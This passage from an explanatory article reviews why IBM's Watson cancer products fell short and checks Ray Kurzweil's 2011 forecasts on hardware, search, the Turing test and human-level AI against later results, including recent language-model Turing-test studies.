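Not all the studies defined agreement the same way, and some were small, so differences of a few points mean little. Local medical practice explains much of the larger differences. Chinese doctors often used two lung cancer drugs that Watson did not offer. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that adding them would have raised agreement in one study from 65.8 to 93.2 percent. In one case, Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation for a man with lung cancer and active tuberculosis. His doctors treated the tuberculosis first because the standard treatment might have spread it and killed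 him quickly.

Some of Watson's advice was out of date. After South Korea's health insurance began paying for newer biological drugs, doctors there adopted them for advanced colorectal cancer, but the version of Watson under study kept recommending older chemotherapy. Agreement between Watson and the doctors fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Sloan Kettering, admitted to STAT that updating the system had been a struggle. The standard treatment for advanced lung cancer had recently changed within a week of one conference presentation, and Watson's trainers could not update it that fast.

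Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of good advice. An unpublished study found that Watson and a Danish hospital's doctors agreed in only 33 percent of cases, but either could have been right. High agreement shows only that Watson can repeat what doctors already do. Survival would be a better test. In one Chinese study, stomach cancer patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived for an average of 30 months, against 16.4 months for the others. But nobody had assigned patients to the two groups at random. Doctors may depart from standard treatment when a patient is too old or too ill for it, and such patients die sooner whatever Watson recommends. STAT found in 2017 that IBM had run no clinical trial that could settle the question. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, thought such a trial was as unnecessary as a randomized trial of parachutes, which nobody had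 run either.

Watson for Oncology was useful in some hospitals. In a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions almost every time, and the manager of a Thai hospital's Watson program considered this a great benefit to patients. In *The Shaming of Watson*, Selanikio argued that the product was solving problems and improving every year, and that people were wrong to treat it as a failure. Hospitals with their own specialists benefited less. At one in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patient details, and on the day STAT visited, Watson suggested a treatment the doctors had already identified. IBM shelved the product at the end of 2020.

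### Why the products failed

Medical notes were much harder for Watson to read than quiz clues and encyclopedias. Clues are short, carefully edited and grammatical, while doctors' notes are full of acronyms, private shorthand and mistakes, and every doctor writes differently. Chin's team spent many hours on the problem. She told STAT that getting a machine to read medical records had proved "a lot harder than anyone thought".

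IBM's work with the University of North Carolina supports this explanation. After about a year of misunderstanding each other, the cancer doctors and IBM's engineers found a task that suited Watson, reading thousands of published research papers and linking the gene mutations they mentioned to a patient's genetic profile. This sometimes turned up treatments that the doctors might have missed. Published papers are much more like the texts Watson had used on television than doctors' notes are. But the resulting product did not sell well enough, and IBM dropped it in 2020 too.

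Cancer treatment decisions also often lack known correct answers, which Watson's design depended on. DeepQA learned how to weigh its evidence by training on thousands of old clues with their answers. STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering specialists train the system on bladder cancer. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the specialists had little evidence for any of the options but still had to choose a colour for each. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," one of them said.

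Watson could in principle have learned from patients' outcomes after treatment, but Chin explained that this would take far more data than any one hospital has. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients is a small number once researchers divide them into groups that respond differently to a drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals supplying it with records. IBM bought data companies partly to get more of this data.

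Other causes had little to do with AI. MD Anderson changed its records system, which would have disrupted any software connected to the old one. IBM also chose an extremely hard goal and advertised it before it had a product. According to a business-school case by Vuori (2023), senior managers and the media claimed that Watson would soon be better at diagnosis than the sharpest doctors. The North Carolina doctors had seen Watson on *Jeopardy!* and assumed it was an answer machine. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT that IBM's marketing had outpaced its ability to build a product.

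The Watson name became confusing as IBM applied it to more products. Darrow (2017) observed in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* that IBM was offering Watson for almost any business opportunity, whether in finance, drug development or sports coverage. By 2021 the name covered a collection of tools for automating routine work in areas such as accounting and customer service, and IBM claimed 40,000 customers for them. These tools and the cancer products were largely different software from the machine that won the quiz, so neither the tools' sales nor the cancer products' failure reveals much about that machine.

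### What the failure tests

The failure of these products is relevant to an assumption in Kurzweil's wider argument, that the language skill Watson showed on television would carry over to other uses of language. The failure does not refute his column, because the column made no forecast about IBM's sales.

The MD Anderson project is the better test of that assumption, because there Watson had to read a new kind of text. It read some records well enough to impress a specialist, but Chin's team found the work far harder than expected, and Lohr reports that Watson had trouble with doctors' notes and patient histories. Watson for Oncology is weaker evidence of how well Watson could read, since its recommendations came from doctors, not from its reading. But if Watson could have worked out sound treatments from the literature, IBM would hardly have needed those doctors to spend years supplying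 them. Together, the two projects suggest, much as Ferrucci had warned, that Watson's skill transferred only in part, and least where the writing was messy and the right answer uncertain.

The counterargument is that a company can fail while its field advances. Computational Legal Studies' *MD Anderson Drops IBM Watson* doubted that the project's collapse was a setback for AI in medicine, because other technology companies and free software had by then given hospitals alternatives to Watson. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in 2019 that natural language processing had become "incredibly better" in five years, a period when IBM was selling Watson to hospitals, but was still "incredibly worse than humans". Strickland (2019) quoted him in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*.

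IBM's language software improved as well. In 2021 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence tested it on standard tasks, such as picking out the people and places in a text, and found it as good as the services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and sometimes better. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, said he was "quite surprised". Wu and colleagues also report a study in which two large language models, neither of them IBM's, matched specialists' decisions in 93 percent of 171 prostate cancer cases. The rate for Watson for Oncology was 73.6 percent in a Korean study of the same disease, but that study had different patients and measured agreement differently.

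## How the column's forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil's deadlines for hardware and search have passed, and his date for human-level AI is three years away. His forecasts did not depend on IBM's products.

### Hardware

Kurzweil expected one server to match Watson's 90 servers by about February 2018, and a personal computer to do so by February 2021. Both dates depend on how fast price-performance improves. The single server needs 6.5 doublings, which would take until the summer of 2017 at one doubling a year, or until early 2024 at one every two years.

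Kurzweil's long-run figure falls between these rates. In a March 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the computing power a dollar buys had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, after inflation. That is 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every 18 months. At that rate, the single server would have arrived in 2021. The pace may have been faster recently, though, because he also said in the talk that prices in information technology fall by 50 percent a year, which means that what a dollar buys doubles every year.

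Comparing Watson with actual machines is a more direct check. Powers (2011) wrote before the match that each of Watson's cores could do up to 33 billion operations a second, which agrees with the reported total of about 80 trillion. An ordinary two-processor server of 2018 could do a few trillion, so matching Watson would have taken about twenty of them. Nvidia's DGX-2, released that year, reached about 125 trillion, but it had 16 graphics processors in one case and cost $399,000.

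Home computers were further behind. Nvidia's top gaming card in early 2021 could do about 36 trillion calculations a second, nearly half Watson's speed, but only in single precision, which keeps about seven digits of each number. Watson's speed is for double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and at that precision the card could do roughly half a trillion. Both comparisons are rough, because searching and parsing text needs little arithmetic at either precision. The gap in memory was clearer. Watson had 16 terabytes, according to *Watson (computer)*, and a typical home computer of 2021 had about a thousandth of that.

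Both dates were therefore too early for running Watson itself on an ordinary computer. Kurzweil was right that cloud computing would make Watson available sooner, since IBM was soon running it for customers over the internet. Question answering on home computers arrived around 2023, when people began running small language models on them. These models needed less memory than Watson and had a different design.

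### Search

Kurzweil forecast that Watson-like language processing would appear in search engines by February 2016. He contributed to this work himself after joining Google as a director of engineering in late 2012. By early 2014, according to Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google*, Google's Hummingbird algorithm was designed to identify the meaning behind the words of a query. Someone who asked "How old is Barack Obama?" could follow up with "How tall is he?", and Google would recognize that "he" meant Obama.

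Three years into his five-year forecast, Kurzweil thought that search engines still could not really read. He said that an article's message is information and that computers "are not picking up on that". He also said Watson did not understand that when John sells his red Volvo to Mary, the car changes owners. He wanted Google's computers to read every page on the web and every book, then hold an intelligent conversation with the user.

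But Kurzweil thought the same of Watson, and in his column he had predicted only Watson-like processing. By that standard the forecast was partly right. In 2016 Google could answer many simple factual questions directly, though it still returned a list of pages for most longer questions.

The larger changes came after the deadline. In October 2019 Google added BERT, a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it, to its search engine and said it would improve one in ten English-language searches in the United States. One of Google's examples was a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. The old system had not accounted for the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Microsoft put a chatbot based on a large language model into Bing in February 2023, and Google began showing generated answers above its results to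 all American users in May 2024. Kurzweil was right about how search would change, but the change took eight to thirteen years.

### The Turing test

The Kapor bet turns the date in Kurzweil's books, 2029, into a forecast with rules.

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor wrote that he could imagine a machine winning Jeopardy!, because the game relies on remembering facts. He could not imagine one impersonating a person, because it would have no body, senses or feelings. He argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write most of it down, so a computer could not pick it up by reading. Kurzweil replied that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed Turing test. Because Kapor had already allowed for a Jeopardy! win, Watson's victory nine years later did not weaken his case.

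*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets demanding rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. A trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer must be taken for a human by at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

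Even a computer that imitates a human perfectly could fail a trial. If the judges cannot tell the four candidates apart and each names one at random as the machine, each judge has a 3/4 chance of being fooled. The chance that at least two of the three judges are fooled is (3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4), or 84 percent. If the rankings are also random, the computer meets the second condition only somewhat more than half the time.

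Kurzweil also wrote in his companion essay that a chatbot based on Watson would probably pass an easier test, the threshold for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. He gave that threshold as fooling 30 percent of the judges. IBM never entered Watson. The 30 percent mark goes back to Turing, who predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not his criterion for passing. His criterion was whether judges would misidentify the machine as often as they misidentify a man pretending to be a woman.

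A program much simpler than Watson soon passed the 30 percent mark. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33 percent of its judges in five-minute chats. It posed as a 13-year-old boy whose first language was not English, which gave it an excuse for odd answers. People congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he called this premature. When he asked the chatbot how many marbles he would have if he added two to a bowl of two, it replied, "Not too many." Kurzweil called the conversation "about typical for the state of the art in chatbots". *How hard should the Turing test be?* notes that he expected a long period of dubious claims, and he deserves some credit for rejecting one that favoured him.

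Large language models have since done far better. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the test in its original three-party form. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Judges who could not tell would pick the machine half the time. The players were 126 University of California San Diego students and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games in total.

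Some of the models received only a short instruction saying they were in a Turing test. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The comparison also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), includes a second experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute games.

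| System | Persona | Minutes | Judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. GPT-5's lead in the longer games was only marginally significant (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*), but a tie would also count as a pass.

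These results count against Kapor's argument. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most judges made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. Kapor had expected a computer to fail on these subjects because it has no experiences of its own. The models had learned enough about them from text to keep up a convincing pretence for 15 minutes.

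Jones and Bergen's results do not settle the bet, however. Kapor had in mind "a smart judge bent on exposing it", but only 12 percent of their judges tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Kapor's judges would also have two hours with each candidate. The models' dependence on the persona is another reason the results don't settle the bet. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what appearing human required. He thought the test increasingly measured humanlikeness rather than intelligence, since AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people, and the models won partly by making human mistakes.

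Other experiments suggest that people can still do somewhat better than chance. *Who are you?* describes an online game where more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players recognised it 60 percent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants picked out the real group discussions from ones written by a model 61 percent of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, covering 37 AI systems and more than 72,000 tests, in tasks that range from conversation to describing pictures.

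The bet remains open until the end of 2029, though Kurzweil can call for a session before then if he raises the money for it. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. That seems reasonable. The models have three more years to improve, and the main risks to Kurzweil are expert judges and chance in the ranking.

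### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil repeated his date in the March 2025 talk, and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported in September 2026 that he still held to it. In an October 2024 interview he said that to reach human level, a machine would have to equal or beat any human, not just a typical person, at anything a human can do.

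Matching the best surgeon, novelist or physicist is much harder for a machine than impersonating an ordinary person for two hours, as Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor requires. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet and still be wrong about human-level AI, even though he has always treated passing such a test as the sign that AI has reached that level.

Kurzweil says hardly anyone agreed with him at first. After he published the date in 1999, Stanford held a conference on it, and he recalls that most experts there expected human-level AI to take a hundred years. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, he says, the consensus was 25 to 50 years.

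Many forecasts are now close to his. Metaculus users' median date for an AI to pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges is May 2029, with a range from late 2026 to 2033. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, the scenario's final stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect it to take longer because growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow, though AI could speed up the research enough to compensate.

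Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Progress had been faster than the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) expected. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This makes Kurzweil's date of 2029 more plausible than it looked in 2011, but it is weaker evidence that machines will meet his full definition by then, because he would be wrong if they still lacked even one important human skill.

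### A different method

The progress since 2011 came from large language models rather than from improvements to Watson. DeepQA had separate programs for grammar, dates and geography, while a large language model is a single neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little so that the network gets better at predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. The network learns grammar and geography because they help with that prediction. Today's models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

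In 2002, Kurzweil thought the software of intelligence would come largely from studying the brain, and that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through its capillaries and record its connections. In 2014, he said his team at Google would "actually encode" facts such as what happens when John sells his Volvo. Language models needed neither this study of the brain nor facts encoded in this way. Kurzweil did foresee that machines would read enormous amounts of text, but he expected them to master basic language skills first, whereas language models acquired those skills by reading.

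The change from DeepQA to the transformer is consistent with Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which allows for one technology replacing another. But his smooth curve measures computing power per dollar, and no similar curve shows how well machines use language. In 2011 nobody could have used his curve to predict that a better design would appear six years later, or that one would appear at all.

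Cheap computing still mattered a great deal, because training a large language model takes so much of it. This supports Aaronson's suggestion that a shortage of computing power, more than ignorance of the brain, had been holding AI back. Language models were also built more or less from scratch, which counts against Paul Allen, who had seen no exponential progress in attempts to build intelligence that way. Kurzweil was right that more computing would lead to machines that handle language well, but those machines did not come from Watson's design.
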